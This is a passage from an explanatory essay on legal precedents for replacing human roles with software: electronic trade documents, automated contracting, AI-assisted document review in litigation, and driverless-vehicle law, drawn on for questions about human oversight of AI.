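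Remote notarisation also divides the notary's job between software and a person. Software can do most of the work of identifying the signer. The notary still judges whether the signer seems to understand the document and to be signing willingly, and may refuse to go ahead. This is close to AI-assisted oversight, and the legislatures that adopted remote notarisation specified which part of the job an automated check could do.

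### Bills of lading and the trouble with copies

A bill of lading is a carrier's receipt for cargo, and the person who holds it can collect the goods at the port. A trader can sell a shipment of coffee while it is still at sea by handing over the bill, and a bank can hold the bill as security for a loan. Christian Twigg-Flesner, a professor of commercial law, told a UK parliamentary committee in January 2023 that the special status of such documents grew out of commercial custom and that the law recognised it afterwards (*Electronic Trade Documents Bill*).

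This arrangement fails if the bill is copied. If a dishonest seller emails the same electronic bill to two buyers, both files are complete and unaltered, so both pass the 1996 Model Law's test for an "original". That test was enough for the certificate of weight, where the buyer only wanted the true figure, but here two buyers can present the carrier with equally good documents for the same cargo.

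The UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records of 2017 replaces possession with "control". It requires a reliable method to identify one electronic record as the transferable record, keep that record under control from its creation until it ceases to have effect, and preserve its integrity. A person meets a legal requirement of possession if a reliable method establishes that they have exclusive control of the record and identifies them as the person in control. The holder of a bill hands it over by transferring control of the record, which ends the holder's own control.

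Other copies of the file can exist, but they do not entitle anybody to the coffee. The Model Law does not prescribe a technology, so a company could keep a central register or use a distributed ledger, a database that many computers maintain together. A stocktaking note by UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the drafters also had to change the test of integrity. A bill of lading gains entries as it passes between traders, so the method must preserve everything that people properly add to the document, not only its first version.

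The United States had used a similar idea since 1999, when UETA included a section on transferable records. Congress adopted a narrower version in E-SIGN. Wittie and Winn list electronic documents of title, and promissory notes not secured by land, among the important matters that UETA covers and E-SIGN omits.

The UK bill, which became the Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023, also relies on control. Twigg-Flesner supported it but pointed out that its drafters looked for an electronic equivalent of possession, when they could instead have reproduced the function of possession, which is to show who is entitled to the goods and let that person transfer the entitlement. A register of entitled persons would do this without any concept of possession.

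Regulators face a similar choice with human oversight. A regulator who looks for an equivalent of a human reviewer will want something that examines each file and can reverse the result. A regulator who decides that the reviewer's purpose was to reduce wrongful refusals might prefer a different arrangement, such as better testing beforehand and a generous right of appeal.

Twigg-Flesner also explained that the drafters made the more modest choice because traders and lawyers around the world already understand the rules on possession, and a new system would have had to run alongside the paper one for years. With control standing in for possession, the existing rules could apply to both paper and electronic documents.

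### Contracts that nobody read

In all these cases a person still signs, watches or holds something, but nobody does when computers trade with each other. Wittie and Winn trace the legal worry about this to the early 1980s, when American businesses began moving their ordering from people with telephones and fax machines to automated systems.

Suppose a furniture maker's stock system detects overnight that oak is running low and orders more from a timber supplier's sales system, which accepts. Contract law traditionally describes an agreement as two parties expressing their will to each other, but nobody at either company knew about this exchange when it happened.

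Under section 14 of UETA, as published in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A person can also make a contract with an electronic agent, for instance by taking a step that she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the deal. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted UETA, so in most of the country these rules cover AI agents as well as simpler ordering software.

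The 2005 UN Convention contains a similar rule for international contracts. Kern explains in *From Code to Consent* that Article 12 protects contracts made between an automated message system and a person, or between two such systems, even if no human reviews each action the system takes. The drafters had fairly predictable software in mind, although they accepted in their explanatory note that future systems might, "at least in theory", act autonomously.

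UNCITRAL returned to the subject in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, published with a guide for legislatures (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law covers both software that follows fixed rules and AI systems whose output nobody can predict. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened". The same rule applies to individual actions under a contract, such as an automated system's rejection of an insurance claim.

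These rules make the machine's action legally effective by attributing it to a person or company. Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the action is attributed by whatever procedure the parties have agreed. If they have agreed none, it is attributed to the person who uses the system to take that action. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action, since the company that runs the software may be a platform with no stake in the deal. The furniture maker is therefore the buyer of the oak, even though it rents its stock system from somebody else and no employee knew about the order.

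None of this implies that the stock system exercised judgment. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. The drafters therefore avoided the word "autonomous" and wrote of a system's "actions" because "decisions" might have suggested a mind. Kern reports that most German lawyers likewise treat AI as its user's tool and find the necessary intention in the user's choice to use it. On this view, the user's general wish to buy oak when stocks are low covers each later order.

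### When the machine does something unexpected

Under Article 7, a company cannot disown an action just because the outcome surprised it. This could be harsh, so Article 8 lets countries adopt an exception. The exception applies only if the company could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the company did not expect it.

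If a fault makes the supplier's system offer oak at €1 a cubic metre instead of the usual €1,000, a buyer who notices the error and orders a warehouse full cannot hold the supplier to the price. At €900 the supplier would probably be bound, because the buyer could easily take the offer for an ordinary discount.

The exception is harder to apply when the buyer is also a machine, because nobody notices anything at the time. A Singapore court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which concerned seven fully automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate. Under the law on mistake, the result depended on what the party that gained from the trades had known. Since no person had known about the trades as they happened, most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known and intended up to that point, and held that the trades were binding.

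UNCITRAL considered writing a similar rule, under which a system's design and the circumstances in which somebody put it into operation could show its user's state of mind. It decided instead to leave the matter to judges.

Companies can also settle some of these questions in advance. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a working draft for the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) provide contract terms based on the Model Law for businesses whose legislatures have not yet enacted it. They call defining an unexpected outcome one of the hardest parts of the subject and offer three definitions. Suppose a contract allows automated timber orders of up to €50,000 and lets each company set a lower limit. The furniture maker sets its limit at €20,000 and usually orders about €8,000 worth, but one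 night its system orders €45,000 worth.

| An outcome is unexpected if it... | Is this order unexpected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | No | The contract allows orders of up to €50,000 |
| Was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Uncertain | The order is far larger than usual, but within the agreed range |
| Deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set | Yes | The furniture maker had set a limit of €20,000 |

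The version based on the user's settings favours the company whose system went wrong, because the supplier probably cannot see those settings. The version based on the contract is more predictable, but it would bind the furniture maker to an order it had expressly told its system not to place.

### Does automation strain functional equivalence?

In *Contract Automation*, Twigg-Flesner (2024) argues that functional equivalence, the method behind electronic signatures, may come under too much strain as automated contracting grows. He thinks reliance on it reflects a preference for extending existing rules over writing new ones for digital trade. In his evidence on trade documents, he had already identified its hidden assumption that the old rules are still the most suitable. The method tests whether email can serve the same purpose as paper, but not whether that purpose still needs to be met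 in the same way.

UNCITRAL partly agrees. Its stocktaking note records that recent texts, including the Model Law on Automated Contracting, "have abandoned the functional equivalence principle", because automation may have no equivalent in paper documents. The Model Law's drafters relied instead on non-discrimination, the principle that a contract should not fail merely because a machine made it. The Model Law's guide confirms that they did not try to identify the functions of legal requirements that involve people, or to prescribe how an automated system might meet those requirements.

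The argument against Twigg-Flesner is that keeping existing contract law gives businesses certainty. If automated contracts had their own law, a company would need to know how the other side had produced its acceptance before it could tell which rules applied. In its guide, UNCITRAL gives avoiding such a dual system as a reason for its approach, and Kern praises the Model Law for interfering so little with national contract law. In *Contract Law and Technological Disruption*, an extended critique of the *Quoine* case, Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025) argue that a party's decision to rely on technology does not in itself justify departing from long-standing principles. Twigg-Flesner accepts part of this argument, and warns in *Consumers, Digital Delegates, Contract Formation and Consumer Law* against assuming that every new technology needs new laws.

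Both sides seem right about different rules. Continuity works well for deciding whether a contract exists, since the businesses chose to use the systems and mostly want their deals to count. It works less well where a rule depends on what somebody knew, intended or noticed at a particular moment. In those cases, a court that claims to be applying the old rule has to decide whose mind to examine, and when, without any guidance from that rule.

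### Replacing a medium and replacing an act

After a video notarisation or the transfer of an electronic bill of lading, we can still identify the person who watched the signing or took control of the record. The technology changed how that person's act reached other people and what evidence it left. In the sale of the oak, we can identify the buyer, but no one considered the order. Attribution determines who is bound by the order without changing that fact.

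The gap seldom matters for a contract, because the supplier mainly needs somebody who has to pay, but it matters much more under a law that requires a person to look at a case. If the bank's monitor approves a wrong credit score, attribution makes the bank answerable for the approval, which helps a customer who wants to complain or sue. But attribution, like an electronic seal, cannot show that anybody considered the customer's circumstances, and it does not enable anybody to step in.

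The Model Law on Automated Contracting, like UNCITRAL's draft consolidated text, leaves such duties intact, and its guide specifically mentions human oversight. Under Article 10, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a law just because it used an automated system. So a loan agreement that a bank's software concludes could bind the bank even if the bank broke a duty of human oversight by leaving the lending to software.

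## Courts that accepted software in place of lawyers reading documents

Lawyers preparing for trial used to read their client's documents one by one to decide which the other side was entitled to see. Since 2012, courts have let software do most of that reading. This comes closer to replacing a human overseer than electronic signatures did, because the software takes over work that requires judgment.

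In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including ones that damage the side holding them. This is called discovery in the US and disclosure in England. Under Rule 26(g) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign each response to certify that it complies with the rules, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry". Another rule requires courts to limit discovery when its burden outweighs its likely benefit, a principle called proportionality. Fenwick Elliott's *The use of technology in disclosure* explains that England's practice direction on electronic documents covers how far a party must search but not the method. None of these rules requires a person to read each document.

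### How the software works

Technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, starts with lawyers reading a sample of the documents and labelling each one relevant or irrelevant. The software uses these labels to rank the rest by how likely they are to be relevant. The lawyers check some of the results and correct any errors, and the software ranks the documents again. Once the ranking stops changing much, the lawyers choose a cut-off and read a random sample from below it to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed.

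Two figures describe the result. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds, and precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant.

Suppose a company has 10,000 emails. The software selects 1,600, and lawyers who read them find that 800 are relevant. The lawyers then read a random sample of 420 of the 8,400 rejected emails, or one in twenty, and find 10 relevant ones. They estimate that the software missed 200 relevant emails (20 × 10).

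- Recall = 800 ÷ (800 + 200) = 80 percent
- Precision = 800 ÷ 1,600 = 50 percent

A lower cut-off would find some of the missing 200 but also let in more irrelevant emails, so recall would rise and precision would probably fall. The recall estimate also depends on which emails end up in the sample. If the sample had contained 6 relevant emails, the lawyers would have estimated recall at 87 percent, and if it had contained 15, at 73 percent.

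### The comparison with human reviewers

The best-known early evidence came from Grossman and Cormack's 2011 paper, *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. It used a 2009 research exercise sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, to answer mock requests for documents. Grossman and Cormack selected five results from two teams that used software, one from the company H5 and four from Cormack's university, Waterloo.

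The human reviewers in the comparison were the people who had labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents so that the organisers could score the teams. Their performance on the whole collection was estimated from those labels. If a team appealed against a label, a senior lawyer decided who was right, and the corrected labels became the answer key.

| Subject of the request | Human reviewers | With software: recall / precision | Manual review: recall / precision |
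|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Mostly law students | 77.8% / 91.2% | 75.6% / 5.0% |
| Deals under a particular accounting rule | Mostly law students | 67.3% / 88.4% | 79.9% / 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 86.5% / 69.2% | 25.2% / 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 76.2% / 84.4% | 36.9% / 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | Professionals | 76.1% / 90.7% | 79.0% / 89.0% |
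| Average | | 76.7% / 84.7% | 59.3% / 31.7% |

The teams with software were much more precise on average, although their people read only about 2 percent of the collection. Their average recall was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the human errors were plain mistakes. One professional reviewer, looking for emails about the destruction of documents, rejected a message whose author planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m.

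The main criticism of the study is that its human baseline was weak. The reviewers labelled each document once for a research exercise, and some were student volunteers, so they may not represent a law firm that trains its reviewers and checks their work. The answer key also changed only where a competing team appealed. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that they picked the two of the eleven teams that seemed most likely to beat manual review. But they point out that the reviewers had more detailed instructions than the teams and worked on a sample with a higher proportion of relevant documents, which should have made the reviewers' task easier.

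The teams used both software and human reviewers, and a person read every document that Waterloo produced. The study therefore compared people who had software to direct their reading with people who did not. It is evidence for AI-assisted review, not for software that decides by itself.

### What the judges allowed and refused

Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, gave the first judicial approval of such software in February 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Five women had sued an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination, and the search covered about three million emails. Peck had already published an article in favour of the technology. The two sides had agreed that MSL could use the software but disagreed about how, and Peck did not order anyone to use it.

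Peck accepted most of MSL's plan. Senior lawyers would train the software on a random sample of 2,399 emails and on others they found with keywords. They would then check at least 500 documents in each of seven rounds, with more rounds if the results were still unstable, and finally read 2,399 of the documents the software had rejected. MSL promised to show the women every document it used in this process and how its lawyers had labeled it, except for legally privileged documents.

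But Peck refused to let MSL decide in advance to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, a review MSL expected to cost $200,000. He called the proposal a "pig in a poke" because nobody could yet know how many important emails ranked lower.

The women later objected that the ruling gave MSL's lawyers "cover" from their duty to certify that what they handed over was complete. Peck answered that no lawyer could honestly certify this for three million emails, whatever the search method, and that the rule did not require it for responses to discovery requests. Citing Grossman and Cormack, he also called it a myth that manual review is the "gold standard". Like UNCITRAL's drafters, he did not hold the new method to a standard that the old one had never met. Rose and Falletta (2012) report that the district court adopted his ruling that April over the women's objections.

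Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale S.A.* (2015), Peck approved a review plan that two mining companies had agreed on. He wrote that it was now "black letter law" that courts would permit the technology when the party producing the documents wanted to use it. He was less firm about disclosure. According to the law firm Orrick, he remarked that a party does not always have to reveal the irrelevant documents it used to train the software.

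In *Hyles v. New York City*, the plaintiff wanted the court to make the city use the software, but the city preferred keyword searches. According to K&L Gates' *A Responding Party Cannot be Forced to Use Technology Assisted Review* (2016), the city cited the cost and doubted that the two sides could cooperate well enough to train the software. Judge Peck thought the software was the better tool but refused to impose it, because he held that the party with the documents is best placed to choose how to search them. He wrote that refusing to use the software might one day be unreasonable, but "We are not there yet" (Peck (2016), in *Hyles v. City of New York*).

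England followed in February 2016, when Master Matthews of the High Court approved the use of predictive coding in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*. The parties had agreed to use it and asked for the court's approval. They had cut 17.6 million documents to 3.1 million by removing duplicates, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Predictive coding in the disclosure process*. Matthews relied partly on *Da Silva Moore* and found "no factors of any weight" against predictive coding, according to K&L Gates' *For the First Time, English Court Approves Use of Predictive Coding* (2016).

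In all three approvals, the parties had agreed to use the software. An Irish court went further in 2015 and approved predictive coding despite the defendants' opposition.

### When a language model makes the final decision

The software in these cases learned from documents that lawyers had labelled. Newer tools use language models, which can follow written instructions about what is relevant. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such tool, Relativity aiR, achieved 89 percent recall and 85 percent precision on 1,600 documents from a real case. These figures measure agreement with human reviewers' labels, so they don't show whether the tool was better than the reviewers.

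A larger study by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026 seemed to show that aiR was better than a team of 24 people using older software. On 45,004 documents from opioid litigation, aiR found 87.7 percent of the relevant documents (recall), and 28.6 percent of the documents it selected were relevant (precision). The team reached 64.4 percent recall and 39.2 percent precision. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the AI review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the team.

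But the two reviews had different final steps. aiR's selections were final, while junior lawyers read the older software's selections and made the final decisions. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data with the same final step for both. When the junior lawyers decided, recall was 64 percent for the older software and 59.5 percent for aiR. When each tool's selections were final, recall was 97.2 percent for the older software and 88 percent for aiR, although the older software had selected about three-quarters of the collection. They conclude that the methods are comparable.

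The junior lawyers had rejected 34 percent of the documents that the study's expert considered relevant, so giving them the final decision sharply reduced recall with either tool. But after seeing the AI's reasoning on documents he had rejected, the expert changed his own mind about ten of them. Cameron points out that nobody tested whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him.

The study also showed a weakness in the usual quality check. The team sampled the documents it had set aside and concluded that its recall was 100 percent, when it was actually 64 percent. Cameron explains that the check could not detect relevant documents that the human reviewers had wrongly rejected. A bank that sends flagged loan files to an employee could make the same mistake if it tested its monitor but not the employee.

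In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal court in California accepted LinkedIn's use of aiR to make the final decisions on relevance while people checked samples from each category. The July 2026 ruling does not bind other courts, but *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) calls it the first federal decision to accept this and notes that the plaintiffs did not challenge the use of AI itself. They asked for error estimates, among other things, and the judge refused because they had not identified a "specific deficiency" in what LinkedIn produced, according to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026).

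In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, Twigger describes an agreement in another 2026 case that allows AI review but requires a human to confirm which documents are privileged, meaning the party may keep them confidential. A party that hands over a privileged document by mistake may lose that protection.

### Would the same reasoning cover AI oversight?

Judges could accept the software because the rules did not specify a human reader, lawyers could compare its performance with people's, the other side could challenge the result, and a lawyer was still responsible for it. The bank with the automated monitor could make someone responsible for the monitor's results, but it could only partly meet the conditions on measurement and challenge. Most human-oversight laws also specify that a human must do the overseeing.

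Whether software can replace human review depends mostly on how the law words the duty. A duty to make a reasonable inquiry leaves the method open, so Peck could approve the software by interpreting the existing rules. A law that only required the bank to take reasonable care against discriminatory scoring would also leave the method open. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires oversight by natural persons, and software is not a natural person, however high its recall. Even in *Da Silva Moore*, Peck insisted that it was "not a case of machine replacing humans", since senior lawyers trained the software and checked its work.

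The bank could measure how well the monitor does some of its tasks. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 300 files, including 80 of the 100 with wrong scores, so its recall was 80 percent and its precision was 27 percent. In practice the bank would have to estimate recall by sampling the unflagged files. But while a senior lawyer can settle whether an email is relevant by reading it, the bank may never learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. An AI monitor with a low measured error rate may therefore still make mistakes that nobody can recognise.

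Recall and precision also measure only the corrective role of oversight. That was enough for document review because nobody has a dignity interest in having a human read a company's emails. But an applicant may want a person to hear her explanation, and these figures do not measure whether that happens.

A litigant has a lawyer, a strong motive to find gaps, and often some idea of what the missing emails should say. The women suing MSL had worked there and could inspect the documents that trained the software. By contrast, a loan applicant sees only her own result and may not know that a monitor exists. The *Schulte* ruling suggests that even litigants can struggle to identify a specific deficiency without the error figures. According to DISCO, a software vendor, another judge in the same district made Uber hand over a sample of irrelevant training documents two days after that order, because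 its opponent had questioned a particular figure. The bank's nearest equivalent to an opposing lawyer would be a regulator with the power to demand such samples.

Accountability would be easier to copy. A legislature could require a named bank officer to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that the monitor works. Like the lawyer's signature, this certification would cover the process rather than each decision. It would also give the officer a reason to find out how well the monitor performs, as long as she had the authority to switch it off.

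Document review also leaves time to correct mistakes, which oversight often does not. A judge can order another search before the trial begins, but an applicant wrongly refused a loan may lose the house she wanted to buy before anyone samples her file.

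## Road-traffic law and the requirement of a driver

Judges could accept software in discovery without changing the rules, because those rules never required a human reader. Road-traffic law did require a human, and it is the clearest case so far of a law that was changed to let a machine replace a person it had required. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that aligns traffic rules among its member states, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver and defines a driver as a person. When cars began to drive themselves, the member states added a rule that deems this requirement met when a machine does the driving.

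### How the Convention came to allow cars without drivers

Under Article 8 of the Convention, a driver must not only be present but also be fit and skilled enough to drive, and must "at all times be able to control his vehicle". Article 13 also requires drivers to keep the vehicle under control in all circumstances.

By 2013 these rules were raising doubts even about systems that only helped a human driver. A car that brakes by itself before a collision reacts faster than its driver could, so the driver is arguably not in control for a moment. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) records that OICA, the carmakers' international association, proposed new wording to settle whether such systems were compatible with the treaty.

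According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Autonomous Driving*, the UN notified governments of an amendment to the treaty in September 2014 and expected it to take effect in spring 2016. It took effect as expected, and the consolidated treaty on the Dutch government's website (Overheid.nl, 2022) includes it as a new paragraph in Article 8. The paragraph treats a system that influences the driving as compatible with the duty of control if the system meets international technical rules for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. Either way there had to be a driver, so a car that nobody on board could drive would still have broken the treaty.

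Article 34 bis, which was inserted after Article 34 and took effect on 14 July 2022, removed that obstacle. In the text that the United Nations circulated, the driver requirement is "deemed to be satisfied while the vehicle is using an automated driving system" that complies with the country's technical regulations for vehicles, any international ones that apply, and the country's legislation on how vehicles using such systems may operate.

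The rule applies only in the territory of the country whose regulations and legislation the system meets, so a car that qualifies in Germany does not automatically qualify in France. The rule also applies only "while" the system is in use, so a car whose system switches off mid-journey needs a human driver again at that moment.

In a memorandum to Parliament, the UK Government (2021) emphasised that Article 34 bis works by "deeming" the requirement of a driver satisfied. The article does not make the software a driver, so the drafters did not have to decide whether software can be mentally fit to drive, or what it would mean for software to owe a driver's other duties. One of those duties is to stop and help after an accident. Article 34 bis does not transfer this duty to anyone, so national law has to do so.

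Article 34 bis relies entirely on other rules for a test of good driving, whereas UNCITRAL's deeming rule for "writing" contained its own test, which a judge could apply to any email. Relying on other rules lets governments update the technical requirements without renegotiating a treaty, but it also makes the article only as demanding as those rules. In a country that has no legislation on driverless operation, the old requirement of a driver probably still applies in full.

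### What interpretation could not do for Google

The United States is not a party to the 1968 Convention, but its vehicle safety standards also assumed a human driver. In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets those standards, how they applied to a planned car with no steering wheel or pedals. The regulations defined the driver as the person sitting directly behind the steering controls, and no occupant of Google's car would fit that description.

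Google suggested that NHTSA could treat references to a driver as meaningless, apply them to the software, or apply them to whoever sat in the front left seat. In its February 2016 reply, NHTSA (2016) applied them to the software, reasoning that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

NHTSA read the law as treating a computer as a driver. It warned, however, that this reading "does not end the inquiry or determine the result", because Google still had to show that the software met standards written for people.

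| Standard | What it required | Result of treating the software as the driver |
|---|---|---|
| No. 207 (seats) | A seat for the driver | Google's driver needed no seat |
| No. 101 (controls and displays) | Controls the driver can operate and warning lights the driver can see | The software could count, but NHTSA had no way to test what was "visible" to it |
| No. 111 (rear visibility) | Mirrors and a rear-view image for the driver | The software could receive the information, but NHTSA had no way to test whether it received enough |
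| No. 114 (rollaway) | Pressing the brake before the car leaves "park" | The wording did not require a foot, but NHTSA needed more information and a test |
| No. 126 (stability control) | Tests that measure the angle of the steering wheel | Google could not certify a car without a steering wheel |
| No. 108 (lights) | A headlamp switch for the driver's hand or foot | The reading could not overcome the wording |
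| No. 135 (brakes) | A foot control for the main brakes | The reading could not overcome the wording |

NHTSA accepted that the software might brake as well as the standard demanded. But the standard required the brakes to be operated by foot, which a computer cannot do. NHTSA could not remove that requirement by interpretation, because an interpretation may not make a substantive change to a regulation, even one the agency thinks would be good policy.

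The lack of tests was a separate problem. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks them afterwards by testing. The test for mirrors, for example, starts from the position of the driver's eyes. NHTSA could agree that the view behind the car had to be available to the software, but it would not consider the car compliant until it had a test for this.

Some requirements, such as a seat-belt warning at the driver's seat, also no longer served their purpose once the driver was software. NHTSA noted that a person might sit in any seat and recommended an audible warning whenever an occupied seat had an unfastened belt. Treating the software as the driver here would have satisfied the wording of the requirement but left passengers less protected.

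NHTSA pointed Google to two other routes. The agency could amend the standards through rulemaking, which it admitted can take a long time. Meanwhile, Google could apply for exemptions by showing that its design was as safe as one that met the standards. The letter covered only the facts Google had described, and NHTSA could change or revoke it if new facts emerged.

A regulator that agreed to call the bank's automated monitor an "overseer" would probably still lack a test of whether the monitor detects enough, as NHTSA did with the mirrors.

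### Germany moves the human out of the car

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving, which allowed driverless cars on ordinary roads, entered into force on 28 July 2021, a year before Article 34 bis took effect. According to Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*, the vehicle needs no driver, but a natural person must act as its "technical supervisor" and be able to intervene in an emergency. Germany may have chosen this design partly because the Convention still required a driver without exception in 2021.

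The supervisor can switch off the autonomous driving function at any time, but does not steer remotely. If a driverless shuttle finds a broken-down lorry in its lane and could pass only by crossing a solid line, it stops in a safe state, proposes the manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the scene. She then decides whether to clear it. In Baum and Laux's terms, she acts as a gate when she decides on the manoeuvre and as a switch for the rest of the journey.

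The detailed rules are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the transport ministry's regulation on approving and operating these vehicles. A supervisor needs an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a relevant field, training from the vehicle's manufacturer, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. Anyone with more than three penalty points is ineligible. The supervisor may delegate work to people with at least three years' experience in the field, who must train with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

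If the vehicle has entered its safe state, the supervisor must find out why before she lets it continue, and must record the result. If a defect was the cause, she must drive the vehicle manually until the defect is repaired. The regulation requires permanent monitoring by an on-site supervisor only for test vehicles. In ordinary operation, she can wait until the vehicle requires intervention.

The vehicle's keeper, usually the company running the service, must also have someone take the vehicle on a short test drive and check its brakes, steering, lights and sensors every day before it starts work. The vehicle also needs a full inspection every 90 days. The regulation uses a presumption of conformity in one minor matter, treating the keeper's document management as state of the art if it meets the quality standard ISO 9001:2015.

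A vehicle needs two approvals before it can carry passengers. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle after checking the manufacturer's safety concept and test evidence. Another authority, usually designated by the state, then approves the road network, and must be satisfied that the vehicle can drive there by itself. It must revoke this approval if the keeper uses autonomous driving outside the network, no longer has a qualified supervisor, or can no longer guarantee that someone can switch the function off.

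All of this is in force. A government bill of January 2026, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2026), proposed to accept vehicles with EU type approval as well as those with German approval, but left the section that defines the supervisor unchanged. The regulation, last amended in May 2026, still requires a natural person.

Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, proposes that the government relax this requirement by letting a legal person, such as a company, be the technical supervisor. A company would presumably still employ people to approve manoeuvres, but the law would no longer identify an individual as the supervisor, and the company could more freely reorganise the work or automate parts of it. The proposal would separate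 the role of acting when the vehicle is stuck from that of answering for how it runs, which the German rule combines.

### The UK sets a benchmark and makes a company responsible

The UK took a different approach in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A vehicle passes its "self-driving test" if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. It travels autonomously if nobody is controlling it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A car that is safe only because somebody is watching it therefore fails the test, even though most human-oversight laws would treat that person as a safeguard.

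The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

This benchmark is higher than the average human driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But British traffic law already expects as much of every human driver, because it judges careless driving against a competent and careful driver. The benchmark is therefore consistent with the position of UNCITRAL and Judge Peck, who both opposed holding a new method to a stricter standard than the old one.

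If a vehicle passes the test, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise it for specified locations and circumstances, such as motorways in dry weather. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally expected to be the manufacturer or software developer. This entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle keeps passing the test. It must also be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job.

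Some authorised cars will still have a person in the driving seat. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* gives the Act's definition of this "user-in-charge": someone who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. The user commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, the authorities pursue the authorised self-driving entity. The car may prompt the user to take over, but it must allow enough time to prepare and must remain safe if the user does not respond. Once that time runs out, the user can be liable again.

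For journeys without a user-in-charge, the government may license an operator, who is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The operator's job is much like the German supervisor's, but the Act does not reserve it for a natural person. An operator might therefore use software to detect some or all problems, unless the licensing regulations, which the government has not yet made, require staff to do so.

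These provisions have been enacted, but the part of the Act that contains the self-driving test and the authorisation scheme was still not in force in June 2026. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the safety principles, which the government published in draft that month. The minister, Lightwood (2026), said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final version would go to Parliament in 2027. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation in the second half of that year. The rules on permits for automated passenger services are already in force, and have been since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

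### The global regulation of 2026

Article 34 bis refers to international technical rules, and until recently there were none for fully autonomous cars in general. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted for a set of such rules. They require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, show that its virtual tests are credible, and keep reporting on performance after the cars are on the road. The vehicle must record safety data.

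The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations to fit vehicles without traditional driver controls. NHTSA had told Google that it could not make changes of this sort through an interpretation.

There were two votes because countries belong to two different agreements on vehicle standards. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, explains that under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* notes that countries in that group still have to write the rules into their own law.

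As of late 2026, the global regulation that the forum approved under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force either. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives them six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do so. It is therefore likely to take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, not within about a month, as UN News expected.

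### What the deeming rule depends on

Article 34 bis is short because national law supplies most of what makes it workable.

| Element | Article 34 bis | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | National technical rules and any applicable international ones | Detailed requirements for detecting hazards, weighing risks and avoiding collisions | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers |
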